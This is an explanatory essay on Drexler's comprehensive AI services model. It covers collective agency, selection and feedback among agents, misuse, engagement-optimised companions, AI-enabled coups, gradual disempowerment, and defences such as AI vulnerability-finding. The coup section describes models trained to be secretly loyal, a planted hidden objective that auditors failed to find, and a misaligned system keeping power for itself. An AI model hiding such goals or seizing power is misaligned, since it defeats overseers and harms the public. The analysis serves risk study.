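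*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) presents a simple model of CAIS. In its diagrams, a square is a decision, a diamond is a utility (the quantity the decision-maker tries to maximize), and the other nodes are anything else that can vary, such as the state of the world. A solid arrow means that one thing affects another. A dotted arrow into a square means that the decision-maker has that information when it decides.

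Each service in the CAIS diagram has its own square and its own diamond, and the output of one service can be an input to another. Everitt and colleagues give the example of three services that supply a model of the world, planning and decision-making. One can read such a chain node by node:

1. The world-model service's square is its forecast. Its diamond might be the forecast's accuracy.
2. A dotted arrow takes the forecast to the planning service, whose square is a plan and whose diamond might be a reviewer's score for that plan.
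3. Another dotted arrow takes the plan to the decision service. Its square is an action, and its diamond might be a score for the immediate result.
4. A solid arrow runs from the action to the state of the world, which the first service has to forecast next time.

The diagram has no diamond for the system as a whole, which means that nobody specified an overall goal. Everitt and colleagues accordingly say that CAIS can be seen as a collection of agents, but that the overall system does not fit naturally into the agent view. This partly supports Drexler. However, the arrows still form a path from forecast to action and back, and a system with such a path can behave as if it had an overall goal.

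### An agent made of parts that are not agents

Suppose a shop has 40 boxes of printer paper and wants 100. An engineer connects four parts:

1. The memory is a text file that contains the goal, "100 boxes in stock", and a record of events so far.
2. The planner is a language model. It reads the file, returns one sentence, "Order 60 boxes from supplier A", and stops.
3. The tool-caller turns the sentence into an order, sends it and receives the reply that supplier A has run out.
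4. The loop is a few lines of ordinary code that add the reply to the file and run the planner again.

On the next pass, the planner reads about the failed order and suggests supplier B. The system can pursue a goal and work around obstacles, which none of its parts can do alone. Without the loop, it would stop after one attempt; without the memory, it would keep trying supplier A; and without the tool-caller, it could only give advice.

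A system of connected services is not bound by the limits on each service. Each call to the planner takes seconds, but the loop can run for years if the instruction is to keep 100 boxes in stock rather than to stop on reaching 100. But the goal is in a file that people can read and change, which makes this kind of agent easier to correct than one whose goal is hidden in its weights, as long as the tool-caller has no permission to edit the file.

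Somebody wrote down the paper-buying system's goal. By contrast, the actor-critic method, a common design in reinforcement learning, pursues reward even though neither of its two parts has that goal. The critic predicts how much reward each action will earn and is trained to predict accurately. The actor is trained to pick actions that the critic rates highly. Suppose action A earns 3 points and action B earns 5. Once the critic has learned this, the actor picks B. If the reward for B falls to 1, the critic corrects its prediction and the actor switches to A.

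Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, use this case to develop a formal test. They count a group as one agent if a simpler model, in which the group rationally pursues a goal, correctly predicts what it does. They also look for behaviour that changes when the circumstances do, because any behaviour is rational for something that values every outcome equally. They have also used the approach to measure how far different voting rules turn a set of voters into a collective agent, so agency in this sense is a matter of degree.

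The actor-critic example also gives some support to Drexler's argument about fixed functions. If developers freeze the critic before the reward for B falls, the critic keeps predicting 5 points, the actor keeps choosing B, and the pair no longer pursues the reward. Freezing the planner in the shop's system would not have this effect, because that system adapts through its memory.

### Selection among competing systems

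Engineers deliberately assembled both of these systems, but a population of AI systems can also change its character through selection, if people copy the ones that do well. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, simulated 512 users who each had an AI assistant. They asked three language models to write strategies for three games, with instructions to favour either the group or the individual player, and had the same models turn the strategies into 9,216 short programs.

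In one of the games, each player has a point to keep or contribute. The game doubles the contributions and divides them equally among all the players:

payoff = 2 × contributors / players + 1 (only for those who keep their point)

Everyone gets 2 points if all contribute and 1 if nobody does. But in a group of 64, a player who contributes a point gets back only 2/64 of it, or about 0.03 points. In a group of four, the player gets back half a point, so keeping the point is less tempting.

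After each set of games, users compared results with a randomly chosen peer and were more likely to copy that peer's choice of model and instruction if the peer had done better. In the larger groups, selfish strategies came to dominate and total payoffs were low.

This result depends on the assumed rule for copying, and the players could not communicate or recognize one another. Willis and colleagues present it as the direction in which such pressures push, not as a prediction. Selection can make a group harmful without giving it a goal. Here the population ends up worse off than it could easily have been, which is close to the opposite of what one would expect from a unified agent.

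Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, describes a wider class of processes that no single agent controls. A group walking to a restaurant is a harmless example. If someone wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up, and it hardly matters who walks in front. In Critch's main story, companies automate their management because those that don't will fall behind. The automated companies increasingly trade with each other and eventually use up resources that people need to survive. In another version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do, but the outcome is the same because competition still eliminates slower companies.

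Critch chooses not to call such processes agents, which affects the remedy. Shutting down one badly behaved company does little if a competitor takes over its role, so governments would also have to reduce the competitive pressure. One objection is that AI managers loyal to their owners would warn them, and the owners could then agree to slow down. But each board might tell its AI to consult it less often because rival boards had already done the same. All the boards might prefer slower decisions and still fail to agree. Better-behaved services would not be enough to fix this failure of bargaining among people.

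### Feedback that nobody planned

Systems can also affect one another directly, without selection. In 2011, two simple pricing programs on Amazon reacted to each other and raised the price of a biology textbook to $24 million. Suppose, for example, that one seller always charges 1 percent less than its rival, and the rival always charges 25 percent more than the first. Each round multiplies the price by 0.99 × 1.25, or about 1.24, so a $50 book would pass $24 million after 62 rounds.

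Neither program had the goal of a high price, and neither did the two together. If the second seller changed its rule to charge 25 percent less than its rival, the price would fall towards zero and nothing in the system would act to stop it. The paper-buying system, by contrast, looked for another supplier when its first plan failed. An observer can use this difference to distinguish a feedback loop from an agent.

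Feedback can do great damage anyway. On 6 May 2010, the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. According to Hammond and colleagues, later studies concluded that high-speed trading programs contributed to the crash but did not cause it. They add that such events may get worse if many apparently different agents run on a few AI models, since the agents may all try to sell at once. Willis and colleagues mention a more recent case, in which programs collecting training data for language models took down some small code-hosting sites by sending them too many requests.

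Language models can also create new kinds of instability. In *Sustained Heterogeneity* (2026), models controlled simulated cars on a ring road, where each car follows the one in front. The traffic became unstable, and the researchers used control experiments to distinguish this instability from familiar traffic instabilities.

### General ability from lesser agents

A group of agents can gain abilities without gaining goals. Tomašev and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, argue that general intelligence may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents that each fall short of it, and cite CAIS as a forerunner of the idea. In their example, four agents produce a financial report that none of them could have produced alone. Agent A receives the request, has agent B find news and company filings, agent C extract the figures and agent D analyse the trends, and then combines the results.

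Such an intelligence might have no clear date of arrival. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for groups that routinely solve problems beyond any of their members, across a wide enough range of subjects. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes team may have done this in one subject. The change could also be sudden if someone introduced a better orchestrator. *Role differentiation as ignition of a collective information engine* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which better routing or clearer communication can tip a group into system-wide coordination. The agents stay the same, so testing each one separately would not reveal the change.

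Part of the case for a patchwork has weakened since 2025. Tomašev and colleagues wrote that most models could not complete software tasks that took people three hours, but recent models can complete tasks that take people a week. A single model may therefore become general before any group of narrower ones does. Their economic argument, that a cheaper specialist is often good enough, does not depend on models having that earlier limit.

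Hammond and colleagues treat a group's abilities and its goals as separate risks. For abilities, they cite an experiment by Jones and colleagues in which a capable model with strict safeguards and a weaker model with few safeguards each produced vulnerable code less than 3 percent of the time. When the experimenters divided the work between the two models, the pair succeeded 43 percent of the time. People supplied the goal in that experiment. For goals that arise in the group itself, Hammond and colleagues give only a hypothetical example, in which moderation programs on a social network gradually shift users' political views although each program only filters posts or increases engagement. In early 2025 they knew of no real case of collective agency among advanced AI agents.

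### Agent populations in 2026

*Physics of Agents* (2026) later reported much larger experiments, in which more than 10,000 simulated groups of language-model agents exchanged opinions over several rounds. On questions with a correct answer, the groups became more accurate. A statistical model fitted to some of the questions predicted how individual agents would change their minds on new questions and in new networks, and its predictions for whole groups were close to the actual results. The model handles only one yes-or-no question at a time, which is far simpler than running a company.

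*Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) gives another reason for optimism about prediction, which is that a language model given the same prompt behaves the same way in a test as in a population, whereas people may behave differently in a laboratory. Tests of single agents can still miss a change in the group, because the group's behavior also depends on which agents are connected to each other, and an operator can change the connections after the test.

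Other experiments let agents interact without assigning them a task. *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026) describes 50 agents with memories and invented personalities but no assigned goals. The agents could contact one another on three simulated social platforms, and similar social structures appeared in repeated runs.

*OpenLife* (2026) describes a live system in which some autonomous agents settled into distinct roles. The others addressed one agent most often, another started the most exchanges, and a third stayed on the edge of the group. At first the agents reacted almost only to people. As more agents joined, they reacted increasingly to each other, but they still started little on their own. Their instructions may be part of the reason, since under the default text in OpenClaw, the software behind the project, an agent had "no independent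 goals" and was not to seek power or resources. Anyone who runs OpenClaw can rewrite that text.

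## Misuse, addictive services and concentrated power

AI services can cause harm by serving their clients' goals, even if no service ever acquires a goal of its own. Much of the chapter "The AI-services model brings ample risks" in Drexler's report concerns services that do what somebody wants. A criminal can use a good translation service to write fraudulent letters in thirty languages. A publisher that switches to AI translation can get the translations it wants while its human translators lose their income. Some services harm the people who enjoy them, such as a game that its players cannot stop playing. In a separate chapter, Drexler says that automated research could concentrate the strongest AI in one organization.

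Bounds on a service do little to prevent these harms. They stop it from doing more than its client wants, but these harms come from what the client wants or how it affects other people. Better control may even add to the danger, because an AI system that reliably obeys its owner is a better weapon than one that might turn on them.

The translators' case is an example of structural risk, meaning harm that comes from how AI changes incentives and power rather than from a single faulty system or malicious user. Drexler thought such cases raise political, legal and economic questions, because the people who gain and the people who lose may both have legitimate interests.

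### The attacks of autumn 2026

On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise since September in cyberattacks that used AI. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the attackers used software written for security testing, together with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The AI agents worked faster than people, searched more thoroughly and cost little to run, but the weaknesses they exploited were not new, and the tools gave the attackers no ability that a typical attacker lacked. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC likewise expects AI to change the speed, scale and efficiency of attacks more than the attackers' goals.

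The NCSC named Artex as the tool now getting the most attention. Attackers reportedly used it to compromise the European Commission in October, and according to Martin, the FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups are using it. So far these tools are noisy, which makes them easy to detect, but the NCSC warns that this could change if later ones are designed to prioritize stealth.

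The evidence is very recent. As late as 3 November, Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise to match the surge in newly discovered software flaws.

A fall in cost can produce many more attacks without any new technique. An attempt pays when

chance of success × gain > cost of the attempt

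Suppose one organization in a thousand has a certain weakness, and exploiting it is worth $20,000 to a criminal. An attempt is then worth $20 on average, so it loses money if it takes $50 of a skilled person's time but is profitable if an AI agent can make it for $1. If most organizations fix the weakness and only one in 50,000 still has it, an attempt is worth 40 cents and even the $1 attack loses money. This fits the NCSC's view that good basic security would prevent nearly everything it has seen.

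Security testing also shows why bounds are a weak defence against misuse. A test and a break-in can be almost the same bounded task, differing mainly in whether the system's owner agreed to it. Drexler wanted developers to limit the information a service has to what its task requires, which could leave a testing service unable to check whether the owner had agreed. A supplier that runs a model on its own servers can monitor a client's requests for suspicious patterns, but it can't do this for a model the client has downloaded.

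### From XiaoIce to Character.AI

In 2019 Drexler gave XiaoIce, a chatbot Microsoft released in China in 2014, as his example of an AI that absorbs people's attention. In *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (2018), Zhou, Li and Gao describe it as a companion that meets people's need for affection and social belonging. They optimized it for long-term engagement, measured by the expected number of conversation turns per session. The average reached 23, more than for other chatbots or for conversations between people, and XiaoIce had talked with over 660 million users. *From Eliza to XiaoIce* (2018) gives the longest session in China as 7,151 turns over about 29 and a half hours. The paper presents such sessions as evidence of XiaoIce's value to its users.

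Long chats could also be evidence of harm. Suppose a user has quarrelled with a friend. One reply encourages her to ring the friend, and the chat ends after six turns. Another tells her that the friend never deserved her, and the chat goes on for forty. If developers score replies by how many turns the chat lasts, training makes replies like the second more likely.

Each session ends, so the task looks bounded, but she can start another the same evening. An approval model might not help, because she may well approve of the second reply. Developers could instead ask users a month later whether the service had been good for them, but this is slower and might cost the company revenue. Drexler thought limiting seductive services raised "potentially intractable questions" about values and policy.

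Such questions have reached the courts in the case of Character.AI, which lets people talk with AI characters and create their own. Several families sued the company, claiming that their teenage children had died by suicide or harmed themselves after using its platform, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. The company filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. It blamed high costs as well as potential liabilities from litigation and its dealings with regulators, in an explanation quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). The bankruptcy therefore doesn't establish that the chatbots caused the deaths, or that the company failed only because of the lawsuits.

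Character.AI told the bankruptcy court that it still had "a large and engaged user base". Two days after the bankruptcy filing, a coalition of state attorneys general submitted a notice saying that more than 20 million people used the service each month and that any sale would have to address child safety and privacy (Bot Mutiny, *Character.AI Bankruptcy*, 2026).

AI companions can also offer unlimited patience. Few people have a friend who does, and an adult may reasonably prefer an artificial one to none. This makes it hard to write a rule against harmful companions without also taking away helpful ones.

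### Seizing power with fewer people

A coup normally needs many people to cooperate. Soldiers have to follow orders and officials have to keep the government running, and any of them can refuse or warn others. Researchers who study AI-enabled coups argue that AI could remove this check, because leaders whose AI systems can fight, administer and plan would no longer need those people.

Suppose a plot requires 100 people, and each has an independent 5 percent chance of refusing or exposing it. The chance that nobody does is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 percent. If obedient AI services take over 90 of the jobs, only ten people could stop the plot, and the chance that nobody does rises to about 60 percent. Copies of one model also tend to make the same decisions. If its developer has trained it to refuse illegal orders, all 90 may refuse, but if the plotters control the training, probably none will.

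The plotters might not need to control the systems openly, because someone at an AI company could train a model to be secretly loyal to one person before a government adopts it. When Anthropic planted a hidden objective in a model, the investigators who could only query the model failed to find it, and many customers also have only that level of access.

The services model supports two premises of this argument. Comprehensive services would include military and administrative ones, and well-designed services would do what their clients ask. A rule that AI must never resist correction, like the one in Microsoft's draft code, protects the public only if the people giving the corrections have a right to do so. Drexler expects leaders to keep strategic decisions, but this would not protect the public, because the danger is a leader who keeps those decisions and needs nobody's help to carry them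 out.

Under this model, a small group is less likely to have such abilities to itself. Drexler found it hard to imagine any single system containing more AI capability than the world outside it, because many organizations do research and can run diverse systems of similar ability. Other people could then use their own services against the group. But a group that controlled a leading company or a government's computers might command a large share of those systems at once.

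Some critics doubt that human takeovers and AI takeovers are such separate dangers. People plotting a takeover would have to trust their AI with power while having few people to watch it, so a misaligned system could easily keep the power for itself. Reliable bounded services would reduce that risk, giving the plotters one less reason to hesitate.

### Institutions that stop needing people

Ordinary people could also lose their influence without anyone plotting to take it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need people to function. People steer these systems deliberately by voting, striking and boycotting, but also just by working and shopping. In the United States, pay for labour makes up about 60 percent of the economy and consumer spending about 70 percent, so most business is people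 making things for other people.

States depend on people for taxes, soldiers and officials. Suppose a government gets 80 percent of its revenue from people's work. If half the workers strike, it loses 40 percent of its revenue. If AI later brings in most of the revenue and people's work only 10 percent, the same strike costs the government 5 percent. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states funded by oil, which can be less attentive to their citizens because they need less tax from them.

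Competition drives the change, much as it does in Critch's story of automated companies. Kulveit and colleagues add that a remedy in one area can cause trouble in another. A government could tax AI companies and pay an income to everyone who had lost a job, but people would then depend for their living on a state that no longer depended on them. Culture could change in the same way. Until now, harmful ideas could spread only if enough people stayed healthy enough to pass them on, but AI systems could spread an idea however much it harmed people. AI companions would give such ideas an intimate way to reach people.

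Every AI system in this account may do exactly what its client asks, so the services model supports the central claim that well-behaved AI is not enough. The model weakens the claim that people will have to hand over decisions, because Drexler argues that leaders can choose among excellent options without losing much speed. But Kulveit and colleagues think politicians might still formally make the decisions while AI advises them on which laws to pass, drafts them and explains what they mean. Even if Drexler is right about leaders, his argument does not cover the far larger number of people whose influence comes from their work and taxes.

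*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of two such scenarios, points out that accounts of this kind assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Rapid progress since 2025 makes the assumption reasonable for now, but governments could still interrupt that progress, and voters losing their jobs would have good reason to demand it. Kulveit and colleagues reply that companies enriched by AI would use their money to influence policy and public opinion. The comparison with oil is also imperfect. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, although it still needs its citizens to staff its courts, police and army.

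Another possible answer is for people to own shares in the AI companies. Kulveit and colleagues cite Millidge's reply that English landowners lost power to entrepreneurs during the Industrial Revolution despite starting from a strong position. They want researchers to measure the loss of influence, for instance by tracking how many major corporate decisions are made mostly by AI. Governments could also require human oversight or tax AI revenue. Kulveit and colleagues regard such limits mostly as stopgaps, because the more value a limit gives up, the greater the incentive to get around it. They write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

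### Few suppliers or many

Drexler thought automated research could be under either central or dispersed control. In 2019 many companies and universities did AI research, and he saw no reason that automating their tasks had to change that. But if a group keeps its best tools private and they speed up its work, its lead can grow. Suppose two laboratories are six months apart and the leader begins to work twice as fast, which is roughly METR's estimate for Anthropic on well-specified tasks. If the other laboratory continues at the old pace, after a year it will be behind by 18 months of work at that pace.

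Rivals have so far stayed fairly close, and the best models with downloadable weights are only some months behind the leaders. But OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem with a model it had not released, so outsiders may underestimate how far ahead the leading companies are.

Neither arrangement is better against every danger:

| Danger | Few suppliers | Many suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A supplier can cut off a criminal who uses its servers | The criminal can find a less careful supplier or download a model |
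| Addictive services | Regulators have fewer companies to watch, but users have less choice | Users can leave, but suppliers compete harder for their attention |
| Coups | Plotters may need to control only one company | Other people have similar services with which to resist |
| Gradual disempowerment | A few owners gain influence over the state | Competition gives every firm a reason to replace people |

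The autumn attacks show the main drawback of dispersal, because the attackers used cheap open models. But illegal resellers also supplied access to commercial models, so central control can be bypassed too.

Drexler also mentions dividing complementary abilities between organizations, so that they depend on one another and can see what the others are doing. For example, one company might run the computers, another train the models, and a public body hold the keys needed to release them. None of the three could use the strongest services alone. This would restore some of the dependence on other people that AI may remove. It would also slow the partners down, and each would have an incentive to use its AI to learn to do the others' jobs.

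## Defence by advanced services and the promise of abundance

Splitting control of AI among several organizations helps only if they can stop an attacker who ignores the split. Drexler thinks somebody may build superintelligent agents that do not share human values, but argues that a well-prepared world could live alongside them.

In most accounts of an AI takeover, the first AGI agent faces people who have no comparable AI. Under the services model, people would already have superintelligent-level advisers and security systems when such an agent appeared, or could readily have them.

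### Supercapabilities and superpowers

Bostrom lists six tasks in which an AI could have a "superpower": increasing its own intelligence, economic production, developing technology, strategy, hacking and social manipulation. Under his definition, an agent has a superpower only if its ability at the task substantially exceeds that of the rest of civilization combined, so at most one agent can have a given superpower at a time. Drexler uses "supercapability" for an ability that is enormous by present standards, however many others have it.

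An agent that can find a thousand unknown software flaws a day may be able to break in wherever it likes if nobody else can do the same. If defenders found and fixed those flaws a month earlier, the agent would be just as capable but couldn't use them to break in.

Strong defences might also change what an agent tries to do. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) concludes that instrumental convergence predicts agents' behaviour better when they have a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. Without that chance, an agent whose goal is to calculate digits of pi might calculate more of them by trading with people than by fighting them.

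Automated research might still put one developer far enough ahead to have superpowers. Drexler denies only that superintelligence guarantees such a lead.

### Four steps to a stable world

The plan has four steps: contests between simulated attackers and defenders, security systems installed in advance, physical surveillance, and physical protection. In his later essay *Coercive Cooperation*, Drexler mentions monitoring the machines that make DNA to prevent an engineered pandemic. The four steps might apply to that case.

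In the contests, some AI systems look for ways to obtain a deadly virus and others look for ways to stop them. The attackers might split an order for its DNA among twenty suppliers, and the defenders might then compare orders across suppliers. Drexler would run the contests in simulations that err in the attackers' favour, but he would give the defenders far more equipment, because he expects a whole civilization to have far more of it than any one agent.

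Governments or companies would then install the defences that worked, such as a screening program in every DNA synthesizer, before a hostile agent existed.

Surveillance has to establish a reliable upper bound on what an agent could physically do, based on facts such as how many synthesizers it can reach, but does not have to reveal what the agent wants. Physical protection then keeps the agent from doing serious harm, for example by blocking an order or shutting down a laboratory. Crude methods might require strict limits on what people can own, but Drexler expects well-designed methods to need milder limits.

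The usual alternative to Drexler's plan is a single AI agent that takes over the world and runs it according to human values. Drexler thinks nobody could define those values in a way most people would accept, and that powerful opponents would attack before the agent could take control. His plan is also ethically attractive because some AI systems might be persons who deserve moral consideration, and with good security, people could live beside them without stunting or "enslaving" them.

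### Time and resources

The plan needs time, and Drexler assumes that advanced services will arrive before equally capable hostile agents and that people can prepare "unopposed". The first assumption looks weaker now that general agents can break into computers while security services are still far from comprehensive. The second is doubtful even without a hostile AI. Other countries might oppose the preparations, because a system that can shut down any laboratory in the world would look like a weapon to governments that do not control it.

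It also needs resources, and how much depends on the relative costs of attack and defence. Suppose defenders have to spend *r* dollars to block each dollar's worth of attack. They can afford to do so as long as

attackers' share of all resources < 1 / (1 + *r*)

If blocking an attack takes the same resources as making it, attackers need half of all resources to win, but if blocking takes 100 times as much, they need only about 1 percent. Surveillance and defence therefore depend on each other, because defenders have to know that no attacker has reached the share needed to win.

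A discussion under *Gradual paths to collective flourishing* credits Drexler with another reply to the view that attackers have the advantage. In the past, defensive build-ups were hard to tell from offensive ones, so countries could not safely spend heavily on defence. If inspectors could verify that a build-up was defensive, a country might build 100 times as much defence without alarming its neighbours.

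However, the formula assumes that damage grows gradually with the size of the attack. If a single release of a virus could start a pandemic, spending enough on average would not protect against it.

### Who controls the surveillance

Drexler calls for "impartial" security services, but governments already use AI surveillance for other purposes. Schneier on Security's *AI Surveillance and Social Progress* (2026) describes the US Department of Homeland Security's growing use of facial recognition and social media monitoring to track immigrants, journalists and protesters, among others. It argues that the real aim of such systems is often social control.

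Drexler's answer, in *Security without Dystopia* (2024), is "structured transparency", which means designing monitoring systems to release only certain information, to certain people, under certain conditions. An AI program inside a secure system could examine everything but report only specific threats. Investigators could ask a limited number of questions, each about a particular case. Access to old records could expire, and sensitive searches could need approval from several parties, each holding part of an encryption key. Similarly, the United States and the Soviet Union let each other inspect missile sites during the Cold War while keeping other military secrets.

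These limits may conflict with catching threats. Suppose suppliers receive 10 million DNA orders a year, ten of which are dangerous. A program flags all ten, but also one harmless order in a thousand, or about 10,000 in all. If the rules allow investigators to check only 1,000 flagged orders, they will find about one of the ten dangerous ones. A better program that wrongly flagged only one order in 100,000 would produce about 100 false alarms, and investigators could check every flagged order. More accurate AI could therefore improve both privacy and security.

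Even if a defensive system applies its rules accurately, someone must decide who may change them. Requiring several keys to authorise a change protects the public if a court, an opposition party and a foreign inspector hold them, but not if three ministers in one government do. Drexler acknowledges that large systems would be complex, could fail and would have to earn trust. He also acknowledges that an AI able to intervene everywhere immediately suggests a dystopia.

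### Finding flaws and fixing them

Software security is a partial test of the plan, because attackers and defenders both already use capable AI. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that on CyberGym, an academic test of finding software vulnerabilities, language models found under 20 percent at the start of 2025 and over 85 percent in 2026.

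In April 2026, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 partners early access to its Claude Mythos Preview model so they could scan their own software (Davison, 2026, *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach*). This resembles Drexler's second step, because defenders got the tool before most attackers could.

Anthropic also reports flaws to open-source projects, many of which depend on a few unpaid maintainers. By 2 November, its models had produced 37,966 possible flaws. Outside reviewers had checked 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009, or 94 percent, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) explains. The company's public ledger had 7,349 entries, which Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, breaks down using an analysis by the security firm VulnCheck:

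| Status in the ledger | Entries |
|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers but not marked fixed | 4,866 |
| Duplicates | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |
| Marked fixed | 217 |
| Not yet reported | 193 |

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) adds that total findings rose by 11,813 in the eight weeks to 2 November, while only 15 more fixes appeared.

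The ledger probably undercounts fixes. VulnCheck traced 442 published vulnerabilities to Anthropic's work, and notes that the company updates the ledger rarely and in bulk. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, points out that the ledger never includes flaws that partners such as Microsoft find and quietly fix in their own products. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) gave a higher figure on 30 November of 629 patched flaws out of 5,087, which is still only about one in eight.

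The same article reports that Anthropic fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. The company can order its staff to fix its own code, but an open-source maintainer has to check a stranger's report, write a fix and make sure nothing else breaks. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the first 34 he assessed, 19 were not vulnerabilities, six were minor and nine were still undecided. That is much worse than 94 percent, perhaps because Anthropic had begun sending maintainers reports that no person had checked.

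Drexler's plan would need services that repair flaws as fast as other services find them. In 2026, AI sped up finding flaws much more than repairing them, and people remained the bottleneck in checking reports and fixing code.

Delay is becoming more dangerous because AI makes it more likely that someone else will find the same flaw (Zorz, 2026, *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*). Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cut the time before the company publishes details from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others. A maintainer who received 45 serious reports and could fix ten a month would have 35 left at the deadline. The damage seems small so far, since VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 published flaws.

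Defenders can also remove whole groups of flaws at once. Claude identified 493 security issues in 25 open-source projects, including protections that had silently stopped working, and some findings led to fixes in OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers (Ticong, 2026, *Claude Finds 493 Security Issues in Open-Source Code*). The work aimed to reduce the "attack surface", the parts of a program that an attacker can reach. The security researcher Halvar Flake called reducing it the one thing that "reliably works" (Constantin, 2026, *Claude flagged 493 issues reducing the attack surface of OSS code*).

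### HAWK and verified software

Fixing a flaw is much easier before anyone depends on the design. HAWK, a scheme for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message, was designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers. It was still a candidate US standard and had survived two years of expert review. In *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack that effectively halved HAWK's key strength. This took 60 hours and about $100,000 of model use. The designers withdrew HAWK the next day, as PostQuantum.com recounts in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026).

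Cryptographers measure key strength in bits, and each extra bit doubles the work of breaking a key. Halving the strength from 128 bits to 64 cuts the work from 2¹²⁸ steps to 2⁶⁴, a factor of about 18 billion billion.

This is close to Drexler's first step. An AI attacker found the weakness before anyone had deployed HAWK, so nobody had to replace it on millions of machines. But if the AI had found no attack, that would not have proved that HAWK was safe.

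Formal verification can give a stronger guarantee. Programmers state mathematically what a program should do, then prove that its code does exactly that, and another program checks the proof. The proof covers only the stated properties and relies on assumptions about the hardware, so Drexler goes too far when he cites seL4, a verified operating-system kernel, as evidence that practical systems can already be "unhackable". Verification also can't stop an employee from giving away a password. Within those limits, it rules out every attack of a given kind, including those nobody has thought of.

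In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler expects AI to generate code and proofs together. AI's recent success in mathematics makes this more plausible, although most existing software has no formal statement of what it should do.

Defending the physical world would probably be harder. A software company can send a fix to millions of computers overnight, but nobody can do the same for hospitals or human immune systems.

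### Why abundance might favour sharing

Defences are easier to maintain if fewer people want to attack. Drexler argues that AI could reduce the incentive to fight by making everyone much richer. He introduced the idea in a 2018 talk and developed it in a 2024 essay, both called *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*. Economists call an outcome Pareto-preferred if it makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. A "paretotopia" is a future that almost everyone would strongly prefer to the present. In the talk, Drexler imagined billionaires remaining the richest and building starships while the poorest people had "only" orbital spacecraft.

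The argument assumes that each extra dollar matters less to someone who already has many. Drexler models this with logarithmic utility, in which every tenfold increase in wealth adds the same utility. The table gives the gain in utility, using base-10 logarithms, for each of two sides that start with equal shares.

| One side's share of the new total | Total grows by half | Total grows 1,000-fold |
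|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | +0.18 | +3.00 |
| 90 percent | +0.43 | +3.26 |
| 10 percent | −0.52 | +2.30 |

With modest growth, a side that takes a 90 percent share more than doubles its gain and leaves the other side worse off than before. With 1,000-fold growth, taking that share increases its gain by only about 9 percent, and even the side with 10 percent ends up 200 times richer than before.

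Now suppose that each side has one unit and could have a million if they shared. If they fight, the winner gets two million and the loser keeps one. Sharing has a utility of log 1,000,000 = 6. Winning has a utility of log 2,000,000 ≈ 6.3, and losing has a utility of log 1 = 0. If *p* is a side's chance of winning, fighting pays only when

*p* × 6.3 > 6

or when *p* is above about 95 percent. If utility simply equalled wealth, fighting would pay above about 50 percent. If the fight destroyed half the prize, the winner would get no more than its peaceful share, so fighting would never pay.

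The incentive to share depends heavily on the size of the prospective gain. If sharing gave each side only 1.5 units and the winner of a fight got three, fighting would be the better choice for a side with more than a 37 percent chance of winning. Drexler therefore assumes that leaders make one decision about the whole expansion. But 1,000-fold growth could come as about 17 successive increases of 50 percent, and at each one the sides would have nearly as much reason to fight as they do today.

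### Status, promises and haste

People also care about how much they have compared with others. If each side's utility also includes the logarithm of the ratio of its wealth to its rival's, sharing is still worth 6, but winning is worth 12.6 and losing −6.3. Fighting then has a higher expected utility than sharing when the chance of winning is above about 65 percent, instead of 95 percent. Drexler thinks people could keep their relative positions while all becoming rich, but he concedes that a desire for power over others remains a problem. In *Coercive Cooperation* he also notes that his figures may undervalue the joy of crushing an enemy or recovering "sacred national soil".

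Security is partly relative too, because a rival with more resources may be able to take what others have. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler accepts that abundance changes what people want to fight for but does not make them safe. Paretotopia therefore depends on the defences in his other plan.

A peaceful share is also worth less if the other side may break its promise. Suppose a side thinks its rival will honour the deal with probability *q*, and expects to be left with one unit otherwise. Sharing is then worth 6 × *q*, and fighting is the better choice when the side's chance of winning is above about 0.95 × *q*. If *q* is 0.5, a 48 percent chance of winning is enough. AI might increase trust by helping each side check the other's actions. *Defense-favoured coordination* suggests that secure AI systems could act as intermediaries, so that negotiators could use sensitive information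 without revealing it to one another.

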